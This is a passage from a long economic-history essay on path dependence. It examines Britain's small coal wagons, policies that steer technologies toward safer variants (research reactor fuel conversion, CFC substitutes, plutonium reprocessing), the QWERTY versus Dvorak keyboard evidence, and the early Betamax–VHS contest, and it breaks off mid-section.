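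*Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* (Scott, 2001) took the opposite view, as did an earlier comment on Van Vleck, *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999). According to Puffert's summary of the evidence, few coal users benefited from small deliveries, and the wagons were in poor condition, with antiquated brakes and lubrication. Scott estimated that larger modern wagons, owned and controlled by the railways, would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. The social rate of return, which counts gains and costs to everyone, would have been about 24 percent. Van Vleck estimated smaller savings, largely because she assumed that ownership and regulation would not change.

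Yet the small wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and the collieries after the Second World War. Replacing them would have saved a railway little until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone. Regulation also required the railway either to carry the collieries' wagons, however old, at set rates or to pay their owners substantial compensation. The rules dated from a time when private wagons suited both railways and collieries, and the wagons' owners needed protection from the railways. By the twentieth century, these rules helped make a railway's own return on new wagons too low for it to invest.

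Puffert thinks this looks like a third-degree case but leaves the question open, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the property rights. As a rough calculation, suppose the new equipment lasted 30 years and investors would have accepted a 5 percent return. A £100 investment earning 24 percent would then have been worth about £370, a surplus of £270. The old wagons would pass the remediability test only if changing ownership and regulation would have cost more than £270 for every £100 of new equipment.

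Compensation to the collieries would not count towards that sum. Liebowitz and Margolis judge efficiency by whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, and compensation only moves money between them. The costs of negotiation, legislation and disruption would count, as would the loss of any protection the old rules still gave. These seem unlikely to have come to nearly three times the price of the equipment. If Scott's figures are roughly right, and if Parliament could have passed some reform narrower than nationalisation, the wagons were probably a third-degree case.

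They are weaker evidence against markets, because regulation created part of the obstacle. Fragmented ownership did similar harm underground. Scott (2006), in *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion of high throughput technologies*, found that British mines could not concentrate their workings because mineral rights were split among many private owners, which kept the industry locked into low-capacity haulage. In both cases, anyone hoping to profit from a better system would have had to deal with many owners.

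Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about law and politics than about markets, since nobody can own a better law and profit from selling it. This exception is large because laws determine who owns what and who may charge for it. It also covers Australia's mismatched rail gauges, where governments made the decisions.

### Whether any outcome can fail the test

No outcome could fail the test if we inferred, from Parliament's failure to reform the wagon rules, that reform would have taken more political effort than it was worth. Any obstacle that people did not overcome would then count as not worth overcoming. Liebowitz and Margolis come close to this reasoning when they write that if better arrangements are simply too expensive to make, the costs of switching exceed the benefits. David calls such arguments circular, since they amount to saying that market failure cannot happen because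 markets would correct it.

Lewin, whose review is largely sympathetic to Liebowitz and Margolis, calls this the "Panglossian impasse", in which whatever exists is efficient. He defends them by treating the test as a rule about the burden of proof. Just as a court can acquit a defendant without proving the defendant innocent, they can decline to call an outcome inefficient without claiming that it is efficient. David asks why the burden should fall on those who doubt the market. Lewin answers that government action is coercive, so its advocates should have to justify it. That is a reason for caution about intervening, but not for thinking that the established technology is a good one. A shortage of proven third-degree cases is also only weak evidence that markets usually choose well.

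The test can be failed if we estimate the cost of an obstacle separately, rather than infer it from the fact that nobody removed the obstacle. The coal wagon calculation is a crude attempt at this. Events can also provide evidence. Replacement of the wagons began soon after nationalisation changed their ownership, which is good evidence that the old ownership had been holding it back, though it doesn't show what an earlier reform would have cost.

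Some large losses will still pass the remediability test because people could not have avoided or corrected them at an acceptable cost. In their 1998 article, Liebowitz and Margolis mention another classification, by the legal scholar Mark Roe, which separates imperfect paths that are not worth fixing from highly inefficient paths that people cannot correct. The distinction matters most before anyone has built much. Remediability is a sensible test for whether to replace an established technology, but people choosing what to build first also need to know how large a mistake they might be unable to undo.

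## The case for steering a technology's form instead of forgoing it

When a government bans a dangerous technology, users lose its whole benefit, but if the government moves them to a safer variant that does the same job, they lose only the difference in value between the two. Suppose the dangerous variant is worth 100 a year to each user and the safer one 95. Each user then loses 100 a year under a ban and 5 under steering, so users have much less reason to oppose steering.

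Cheating also becomes less attractive. Someone who secretly uses the dangerous variant gains 100 under a ban, but only 5 if the safer one is available. With a fine of 200 and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 20, which outweighs a gain of 5 but not a gain of 100. Similar reasoning applies to states that might break a treaty. And if the safer variant improves with use, the difference of 5 may shrink or disappear as more people adopt it. People would then choose the safer variant without any policy.

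Most writers on differential technological development start from the weakness of bans. In *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper that introduced the term, Bostrom wrote that it is "probably impossible" to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He thought that rules that are sometimes broken might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating machines. He argued that people can still influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps in what order. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that prohibition was "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age".

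The record of bans is more mixed than either quotation suggests. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds that bans tend to fail when people badly want a technology and can make it cheaply and out of sight. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code is easy to copy. Bans have done better where few people wanted the technology, as with human reproductive cloning, or where it needed large, visible facilities. States agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle.

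Sandberg also points out that a ban needs nearly everyone to cooperate, while a safer alternative can get started with one backer. If 20 countries each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build something dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. Likewise, if each has a 5 percent chance of funding a safer substitute, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. This is a good argument for expecting the substitute to exist, but it does not show that the other countries will use it.

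In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) develop the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. Their proposal is broader than steering a technology's form, because it includes defences such as vaccines and safety devices added to an existing technology. The part closest to steering concerns substitutes that provide similar benefits with less risk, and the leading example is low-emission energy. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings would reduce it to about 11 percent of its starting level.

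### Early steering is cheap but poorly informed

Arthur's slow starter, variant B, shows how much timing can matter. The subsidy that a government would need to bring it level with A depends on how many people have already adopted A:

| Earlier adopters of A | Payment to the first adopter of B | Number of people paid | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 63 |
| 50 | 11 | 37 | 207 |
| 90 | 15 | 50 | 383 |

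The initial gap is two and a half times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, but the bill is six times as large. A larger gap means paying each person more and paying more people before B catches up.

The calculation assumes that the government knows which variant to support. In 1980 the technology-policy researcher David Collingridge explained why it often does not. Early on, when people can still change a technology easily, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted what exhaust fumes would do to cities.

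The table shows roughly when it is cheaper to wait. If the only reason to prefer B is that A may turn out to be dangerous, acting at once costs 63 whether or not A is dangerous. Waiting until A has 50 adopters costs 207, but only if A proves dangerous. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of danger is below about 30 percent. If the danger can be confirmed or ruled out only after 90 adoptions, the threshold falls to about 16 percent. The true thresholds are lower, because these figures leave out the harm that A does in the meantime.

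A government that waits may also learn nothing about the alternative. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two variants whose harms become apparent only through use. If each has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and half the economy uses one for a period with no sign of harm, the estimate for that variant falls to about 18 percent, while the estimate for a variant nobody has tried stays at 30. Gans concludes that early bans can have significant downsides, and that making producers liable for harm often works better. But his main case assumes the harm is at most twice the gain from one step of innovation, so it offers little guidance on disasters too large for any company to pay for.

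*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) starts from the opposite worry, that adoption cannot be reversed. In its model, people learn about a technology by waiting as well as by using it, and adopting it slowly now preserves the option of stopping later. So whether to wait depends on what people expect to learn without widespread use. Laboratory chemistry can show that a gas would destroy ozone, for instance, but it is hard to see what experiment in 1908 would have shown the effects of mass car ownership.

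Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and favouring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. He answers that prediction is usually a matter of degree, and that developers should include some easily corrected designs among those they pursue. This is more practical than insisting that every design be easy to correct, although someone still has to pay for the designs that are not adopted.

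### Research reactors and bomb-grade uranium

Research reactors are small reactors that scientists use for experiments, training and producing medical isotopes. Many ran on highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the readily fissile isotope. A thief could make a bomb from the most highly enriched uranium. Since 1978 the US Department of Energy has helped owners switch to low-enriched fuel, which is much less useful for weapons.

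The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) recorded its latest conversion at Kyoto University. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) puts the total since 1978 at 111, or between two and three a year. This total includes reactors that owners shut down instead of converting, so it counts cases of forgoing as well as steering. It probably also includes a few isotope plants, since NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* counted five in an earlier total of 109.

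The Kyoto facility shows why the work has been slow. To hold the same amount of the fissile isotope uranium-235, fuel enriched to 20 percent needs at least four and a half times as much uranium as fuel enriched to 90 percent, and it has to fit into the same core. One of the facility's three cores could use an existing low-enriched fuel, and the owners converted it in 2024. The other two needed a new, denser alloy of uranium and molybdenum. A Korean institute turned the alloy into powder and a French company made the powder into fuel, in a collaboration that took about a decade. NNSA reports that the new fuel maintains the reactor's performance.

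### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard refrigerants for much of the twentieth century. They are neither flammable nor very toxic, but their chlorine destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, as chemists warned in 1974. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halving their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later tightened the schedule to end nearly all production in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

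People kept their refrigerators, while manufacturers switched to other refrigerants, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. As Gans notes, these substitutes cost more at the time, and regulation encouraged both their adoption and the research that made them workable. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and from 1990 its members ran a fund to help developing countries pay to switch. Both measures reduced what a country could gain by refusing to take part.

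The switch away from CFCs began about sixty years after their invention. It avoided the ruinous expense that Arthur's table implies for such a late switch, because refrigerants have much weaker increasing returns than keyboards or railway gauges. A refrigerator works equally well whatever gas the neighbours use, and people replace their refrigerators every decade or two anyway. *Differential technology development* (2022), an early version of the paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, states that their approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. The ozone case supports this claim for technologies whose users do not all need to use the same version.

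### Nuclear power without plutonium fuel

Uranium fuel produces plutonium as it burns. An operator can store the spent fuel as waste, or reprocess it, which means separating the plutonium chemically so that a reactor can use it. Separated plutonium can also go into a bomb. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

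President Gerald Ford responded in October 1976 that the United States should no longer regard reprocessing as inevitable. In April 1977 his successor, Jimmy Carter, deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. American nuclear power stations would keep running but would use their uranium fuel only once. Carter hoped that other countries would do the same, and an international review of the question ran until 1980.

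France, Britain and Japan continued with their plans. France and Japan had little uranium of their own, so they saw plutonium as a route to energy independence and the American alternative as a worse product. The United States had more uranium, so it gave up less. Ronald Reagan lifted the restriction in 1981, but American companies did not return to commercial reprocessing in the following decades. Uranium was cheap, so they had little reason to, and this makes it hard to credit the policy with the whole result. The matter is still open, since the Congressional Research Service (2025) lists a bill before the current Congress to encourage reprocessing.

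### What can go wrong

Steering fails if every variant has the same danger. In each of the three cases, the policy dealt with one identifiable hazard, such as the chlorine in a refrigerant, that engineers could remove or isolate without losing the useful function. Unreprocessed spent fuel still contains plutonium, but it is mixed with material so radioactive that stealing it would be very difficult. Low-enriched fuel does not prevent reactor accidents, and it still leaves radioactive waste. Changing how operators handle plutonium does not address the concerns of someone who objects to nuclear power because of accidents.

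A safer variant may also perform worse. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes developing safer forms of AI first, calls this loss a "safety tax". The uranium programme has reduced the loss by funding better fuel, but NNSA says that no approved low-enriched fuel can meet the requirements of many of the remaining reactors. Until such a fuel exists, their owners face something close to a ban. The plutonium policy offered no comparable help to countries short of uranium, and those were the countries that declined to follow it.

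It can be hard even to tell which variant is safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds purely defensive but might tempt its owner to strike first. HFCs solved the ozone problem but trap a great deal of heat. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to phase them down too, so the mistake was correctable, but that agreement came almost thirty years after the original treaty. The mistake would have been much harder to correct if refrigerators had needed to be compatible with one another, as trains and tracks must be.

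The most troubling objection is that a safer variant can make a technology respectable when people should have given it up. Nuclear history gives this some support. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States promoted civilian nuclear technology abroad while trying to discourage its use for weapons. This spread material that the conversion programme has spent decades collecting. For example, a Venezuelan research reactor that came out of Atoms for Peace operated from the 1960s until 1991. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), most of its used fuel left the country in 1999, but the rest remained a proliferation risk. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reports the removal of the last 13.5 kilograms or so of uranium, 35 years after the reactor shut down.

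An agency that steers a technology can also acquire an interest in its growth. In NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the office responsible for reducing the use of bomb-grade uranium now describes its expertise as a way to "accelerate the American commercial nuclear industry". That need not weaken its safety work, but such an office is unlikely to recommend giving up reactors. The ozone treaty avoided much of this problem by setting dates for the end of CFCs, so nobody could cite the substitutes as a reason to keep CFCs.

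### When steering is easier than forgoing

The ozone treaty was also a ban on one family of chemicals, and it worked better because a substitute was available. Nielsen complains that advocates of differential development dismiss bans too quickly, since a door lock is useful even if it won't stop a determined burglar. Steering often requires giving up one variant of a technology, and its practical advantage is that the other variants remain available.

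That advantage is greatest when many people want what the technology does and could get it despite a ban. If hardly anyone wants it, as with reproductive cloning, a ban is simpler and a substitute may only create demand. The safer variant also has to work nearly as well for the people or states most likely to refuse it, unless somebody pays them the difference. Carter's policy showed that satisfying the average user is not enough.

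The case for steering also depends on partial success being worth having. Each reactor that stops using bomb-grade uranium leaves one fewer place to steal it from, even if others continue. With Bostrom's self-replicating machines, persuading 99 builders out of 100 to choose a safer design would not help if the last one caused the catastrophe. Steering could still reduce the number of people tempted to build the dangerous version, but it would also require a ban on that version that almost no one could evade, which removes much of steering's advantage over forgoing the technology altogether.

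## Whether QWERTY was an accident and Dvorak a better keyboard

The need for steering depends partly on how often markets settle on a worse variant by themselves, and the typewriter keyboard is the best-known case in that debate. David made it famous in 1985, arguing that QWERTY won for reasons that soon stopped mattering and that typists then passed over a better layout, patented in 1936 by August Dvorak, an education professor at the University of Washington. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied that they could find "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout.

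People debating QWERTY have tended to treat four separate questions as one: why its inventors chose the layout, why it won, whether it is slower than Dvorak, and whether a typist should switch. The evidence is good on some of these questions and almost absent on others.

### Why the letters are where they are

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, was by David's count the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. In 1867 he applied for a patent and took on James Densmore as promoter and financier. The keys were at first in alphabetical order. Each key worked a typebar, a metal strip with a letter on its end, and the bars hung in a ring below the paper. Pressing a key swung its bar up against the underside of the page. Two bars could jam if the typist struck their keys in quick succession, and every later keystroke then printed the same letter. The typist could not see the print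 without lifting the carriage, so the error went unnoticed until then.

Sholes was still using alphabetical order in early 1871, but by late 1872 he and Densmore had an early version of QWERTY. On 5 November 1872 Densmore typed a letter to his stepson using the new arrangement. He wrote that he "had to unlearn as well as learn", but was getting used to it by the end of the letter. He didn't explain the change. Galbraith and Kay (2025) quote the letter in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They went through some 600 documents in Densmore's papers and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. The inventors' reasons therefore have to be inferred, mostly from the machine itself.

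One popular story is that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. His letters count against it. In 1877 he worried that losing a twelfth of a second on each letter would cut a typist's speed from 60 words a minute to 30. (It would cut it to 40.)

Another story is that Sholes obtained a list of the most common letter pairs in English and moved their typebars apart. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, shows that such a list would have been little help. Neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam, but the ring had 44 bars, and those for the top row of letters alternated with those for numbers, which kept nearly all of these letters apart. A random arrangement of the letters would have had a better than even chance of separating all twelve of the most common pairs. Alphabetical order separates every pair on the lists that Kay examined.

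But some letters still had to hang side by side, and in QWERTY these were pairs that rarely occur together in English. Kay checked this by counting such pairs in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. Galbraith and Kay give the figure for Dvorak.

| Layout | Pairs on neighbouring typebars | About one in every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY (1873 version) | 146 | 1,000 words |
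| Dvorak | 2,358 | 60 words |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 26 words |

Luck is unlikely to explain QWERTY's score. If Twain's words average a little over four letters, assigning the letters at random to the same positions would produce roughly 17,000 such pairs.

Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that Sholes knew the principle and kept it as a trade secret. The patent he filed in 1875 includes a drawing of the keyboard but does not claim the layout, and they think he avoided a claim because it would have revealed the principle to rivals. That would also explain why the correspondence contains so little about it. However, these omissions also fit David's simpler account, in which Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce clashes. He could have separated the common pairs over several years by moving whichever letters jammed, without anyone stating a rule, and then there would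 have been no secret to keep.

The keyboard's foreign versions are better evidence that somebody understood the rule. On a later Remington machine, the bar for Z hung between those for A and S. This was harmless in English, but Italian has many words, such as *piazza* and *grazie*, in which Z is next to A. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that letters on these neighbouring bars would have been typed in succession 3,375 times in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *I promessi sposi*. The Italian layout swaps Z with W, which reduces the number to 3. The French layout also puts W in that place, and the German one puts Y there. Each letter is very rare in its language. Kay thinks the Remington company was responsible for these versions, so they are evidence about its engineers more than about Sholes.

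Another theory is that Sholes and others first developed the layout for telegraph operators, who needed to type out incoming Morse messages quickly. *How bad is QWERTY really*, a review of the literature, takes this idea from Yasuoka and Yasuoka. It is compatible with the jamming theory, because operators would also have wanted a machine that did not jam. The operators' needs alone would not explain why rare letter pairs ended up on neighbouring bars. But preventing jams did not determine the whole layout either. Galbraith and Kay found several letter swaps that would have left the bars about as safe from jamming, so other considerations could have influenced the final choice.

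Sales may have influenced the QWERTY layout. In March 1873 Densmore placed the manufacturing rights with E. Remington and Sons, an arms maker. Its mechanics moved the R to the top row of letters, which then contained all the letters a salesman needed to type TYPE WRITER. Kay put the odds of this in a random arrangement at about one in 5,000, although that doesn't establish what the mechanics intended. By 2025 he and Galbraith considered the story about salesmen unlikely.

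### Why QWERTY won

QWERTY's early lead was small. A Remington cost $125, the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some competing machines had no typebars to jam, such as Lucien Crandall's, which carried the type on a revolving sleeve. The Hammond and Blickensderfer companies sold machines with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, where the fingers rest, contained the letters DHIATENSOR. Those ten letters can spell more than 70 percent of English words. The industry settled on QWERTY in the mid-1890s, even though engineers were by then removing the mechanical reason for it. Over the next ten years, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

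David attributes this to touch typing, in which the typist memorises the keys. Touch typing spread from the late 1880s, and its teachers first adapted it to the Remington keyboard. David's three conditions for path dependence could then turn QWERTY's small lead into a permanent one.

Popular accounts give much of the credit for QWERTY's success to one contest. In Cincinnati in July 1888, the court stenographer Frank McGurrin, touch-typing on a QWERTY Remington, beat Louis Taub, who used a Caligraph with a different layout. In *Typing Errors*, a version of their argument written for the magazine Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis show that such contests were common and that McGurrin had close rivals. McGurrin won in New York a few weeks later with 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr typed 95.2. At a demonstration in February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph.

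These results make it unlikely that one lucky contest made QWERTY the standard. Liebowitz and Margolis also conclude that the other keyboards had a fair chance and could not surpass QWERTY. That is harder to accept, because Osborne's speed on a different layout is no evidence that QWERTY was faster.

Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis were answering the popular story rather than David's argument, which used the typing contest only to show that touch typing worked. David's argument depends on who taught the early typists. Liebowitz and Margolis note that manufacturers could have trained people on their own keyboards, and that they were still running placement services for typists in 1923. If manufacturers did much of the teaching around 1890, a company with a better layout could have supplied typists along with its machines, and QWERTY's early lead would have mattered little. David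 is probably right if independent schools did most of the teaching and chose QWERTY because Remingtons were common. Puffert finds that David showed some independent teaching of QWERTY, while Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence of training by manufacturers in those years. School enrolments by keyboard and records of who paid for the lessons would do more to settle this than further contest results.

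Liebowitz and Margolis add that QWERTY spread to countries where its American lead could have mattered little. But Remington was selling machines in Europe by the early 1880s, and Kay's figures for Spanish suggest that the company's position did matter. In a Spanish novel of the period, the letter pairs around Z would have come up 1,330 times on a QWERTY machine, once on the Italian layout and never on the French one, yet Spanish speakers still got QWERTY. Kay tentatively suggests that manufacturers did not think a Spanish version worth the effort, and that American exporters then came to dominate the market.

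### The same finding read in two ways

In 2011 Kay took the Twain test as support for David and Arthur. He argued that QWERTY had been an excellent solution to "a problem that no longer exists" and had outlived that problem. In 2013 he attributed its success to "technical merit and not historical accident". Galbraith and Kay now hold that QWERTY was never an accident and should no longer be the standard example of path dependence.

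The disagreement doesn't change the counts from Twain, and much of it is about the word "accident". Galbraith and Kay use it for something random or careless. David explained in 1999 that he meant an event whose causes were unrelated to what later turned out to be at stake, even if the event was rational. Sholes had good reason to care about jamming typebars, but he could hardly have planned for touch typists on machines that no longer had this problem. So QWERTY can be carefully designed and still be an accident in David's sense.

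The fact that QWERTY suited Sholes's typewriter also doesn't show that this machine had to win. Thomas Edison had patented an electric print wheel in 1872, and if a device of that kind or Crandall's sleeve had led the market, nobody would have needed to keep A away from S. The test shows that Dvorak's layout would have been a poor choice for Sholes's typewriter, but not which layout is better on a computer.

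### Whether Dvorak is faster

Dvorak objected that QWERTY made the fingers travel too far. According to Time, he found that typists struck keys in the home row only 32 percent of the time and that the left hand did 47 percent more work than the right. His layout puts the vowels under the left hand and the most common consonants under the right.

The most impressive evidence for the Dvorak keyboard came from a 1944 US Navy trial, which David cited to claim that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days. According to Reason magazine, Liebowitz and Margolis searched several national libraries for the report before finding a copy with a group called Dvorak International. Fourteen Navy typists had practised on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Eighteen others, who started at an average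 of 29 words a minute, improved by only 28 percent with further training on QWERTY.

But the report measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which hid some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Without that averaging, the gain would be a little over 50 percent, still less than the Dvorak group's 75 percent.

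The remaining difference is hard to interpret. The Dvorak group had above-average dexterity but at first typed well below the Navy's standard, so its members had unusual room to improve. The report gives no such details for the other typists. Dvorak was also the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and by later accounts he ran the trial himself while owning the patent. His keyboard may still have been better, but we cannot determine from the trial how much of the gain came from the layout.

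Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University ran a better-controlled trial for the US government, which the General Services Administration published as *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956). Ten typists retrained on Dvorak and needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who received the same instruction on their own keyboard. The QWERTY group improved faster and typed more accurately, so Strong advised the government not to switch.

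Strong's trial is good evidence about retraining, although it included only twenty people. It is weaker evidence about the keyboards themselves, because everyone in it had first learned to type on QWERTY. A beginner has no old habits to overcome and might do better on Dvorak even if Strong's typists did not.

Studies that estimate speed from hand and finger movements can avoid the problem of habit. Kay notes that the three cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated an expert typist on a computer and also found a gain of about 5 percent. Some alphabetical layouts came within 2 percent of QWERTY in the same simulation, so even large rearrangements seem to have modest effects. Puffert reports that Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, later raised his estimate to about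 10 percent based on several newer studies.

Liebowitz and Margolis interpreted the smaller figures as showing no clear advantage for Dvorak. Kay objected in 2011 that an advantage of 2 to 6 percent would normally be enough to win in a competitive market if there were no obstacles.

Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY may be the more efficient layout. Typing is generally faster when the hands alternate, and they find that the hands alternate on QWERTY for six of the ten most common letter pairs and four of the five most common groups of three. The result depends heavily on what one counts. For the ten most common pairs in Kay's own 2011 list, the hands alternate on five with QWERTY and seven with Dvorak. Weighted by how often the pairs occur, the shares are 57 percent for QWERTY and 68 percent for Dvorak. QWERTY does better on some groups of three, including "the", which on Dvorak requires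 the same hand to type two letters in a row.

Galbraith and Kay cite a 2018 study in which Dhakal and colleagues analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers. Self-taught typists were almost as fast as trained ones, and the largest group typed slowly and carefully. No study of that size seems to have compared QWERTY with Dvorak. On the present evidence, Dvorak is probably a little faster for skilled touch typists, perhaps by about 5 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to 10 percent.

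### Whether switching would pay

Strong's trial and two later studies suggest that a typist needs roughly 100 hours to get back to full speed on Dvorak. If the typist is then 5 percent faster, each hour of typing saves a twentieth of an hour, so it takes 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 hours of typing to recover the training time. The table also gives the result for other gains, assuming 240 working days a year.

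| Gain in speed | Hours of typing to break even | At 6 hours a day | At 1 hour a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 4,350 | 3 years | 18 years |
| 5% | 2,000 | 17 months | 8 years |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8 months | 4 years |

By the Navy's figures, typists gained 75 percent after 83 hours of training. At that rate, they would make up for the training time in 111 hours of typing, or about 14 eight-hour days. The claim of ten days was therefore close if the layout caused the whole gain.

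The table probably overstates the benefit of switching to Dvorak, because it assumes that typists get the full gain after 100 hours. According to Reason, six typists at Western Electric were only 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours, and typists at Oregon State University had reached 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100. The table also omits the gain from spending the same hours practicing on QWERTY. In Strong's trial, QWERTY practice helped more, in which case switching would never be worthwhile.

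If the 5 percent estimate is right, though, a full-time typist who spent 100 hours retraining would save 720 hours over the next ten years of work. An employer who paid for the course could still lose money if the typist left within 17 months. Converting the machines was a minor obstacle by comparison, at only $5 each in the 1930s. So the fact that offices didn't switch is only weak evidence that switching was worthless to typists.

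Few people now type all day. *How bad is QWERTY really* argues that even most programmers type too little for another layout to make them much more productive. Puffert, who is sympathetic to David, also accepts that the cost of switching seems to outweigh the benefit. QWERTY therefore passes Liebowitz and Margolis's remediability test for most people who already know it.

Computers have made the layout itself easy to change. The Apple IIc already had a switch for Dvorak in the 1980s, and most modern systems let users rearrange the keys. Few people do this, which Galbraith and Kay take as a sign that QWERTY no longer owes its position to history. But an experienced typist who switched would still need the 100 hours of retraining, so staying with QWERTY reveals little about which layout that person would have chosen at the start.

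Someone learning to type for the first time doesn't have to retrain, so even a small advantage could make Dvorak worthwhile. But QWERTY is more useful to know because almost every shared computer has it, which is the network effect that David described. A large trial that randomly assigned beginners to either layout would show how much speed they give up by learning QWERTY for compatibility.

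## Whether VHS beat a better videotape format

In the late 1970s Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, two incompatible videocassette formats, competed for the home market, and VHS won. Many people believe that Betamax had the better picture and lost anyway. Arthur wrote in a 1990 article that if this was true, the market had not chosen the best outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis expect markets to avoid costly mistakes when each competing technology has an owner with money to promote it, as both formats did. A victory for the worse format would therefore be strong evidence against their view.

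### From one hour to four

The rivals had worked together before. In 1970 Sony, JVC and JVC's much larger parent company, Matsushita, agreed to share video patents and to support the U-Matic, a cassette recorder that Sony introduced in 1971. It was too big and expensive for most homes, but schools bought it. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992) report in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* that Sony came to regret the agreement. Sony had seemed ready to make a smaller machine, but its partners were not, and it accepted a bulkier design to keep their support.

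This time Sony did not wait for partners. It was already preparing to manufacture the Betamax when it first showed the machine to RCA, a large American television maker, in September 1974. RCA had tested 200 of its own recorders with American customers and concluded that people needed at least two hours of recording time, but the Betamax offered only one. Matsushita raised the same objection in December. Sony launched the machine in Japan anyway in April 1975, for 229,800 yen, or about $800.

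Sony still hoped to win Matsushita over. Liebowitz and Margolis, drawing on a history by James Lardner, describe a meeting in April 1976 at which the companies played a children's programme simultaneously on the Betamax, JVC's VHS machine and a third recorder from a Matsushita subsidiary. (Cusumano and colleagues think Sony first saw VHS in March.) JVC's machine was considerably smaller than Sony's and could record for two hours. Otherwise the two were so alike that one Sony man called VHS "a copy of Betamax". That summer Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry proposed that JVC adopt the Betamax or negotiate a common format, but the talks failed. JVC launched VHS in October 1976.

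Sony had a two-hour machine on sale five months later. By then RCA wanted more. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a recorder that could "record a football game", which meant at least three hours. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and had a four-hour version in about two months. RCA began selling it that summer with the slogan "Four hours. $1000. SelectaVision." Within months VHS was outselling Beta in the United States. It overtook Beta in world production in 1978, as these figures from Cusumano and colleagues show:

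| Year | Beta recorders made (thousands) | VHS recorders made (thousands) | VHS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 39% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 44% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 60% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 61% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 66% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 72% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 80% |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 92% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 96% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 99.7% |

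Liebowitz and Margolis call the market's choice of VHS "decisive and immediate" and put Beta's world share in 1983 at 12 percent. Cusumano and colleagues put it at 25 percent that year, and annual sales of Beta machines rose until 1984. The choice was decisive, but it doesn't look immediate outside the United States.

### A bigger cassette or a smaller one

The main technical difference was cassette size. Sony wanted a paperback-sized cassette that would be easy to carry. JVC wanted room for two hours of tape, and its cassette had about 27 percent more volume.

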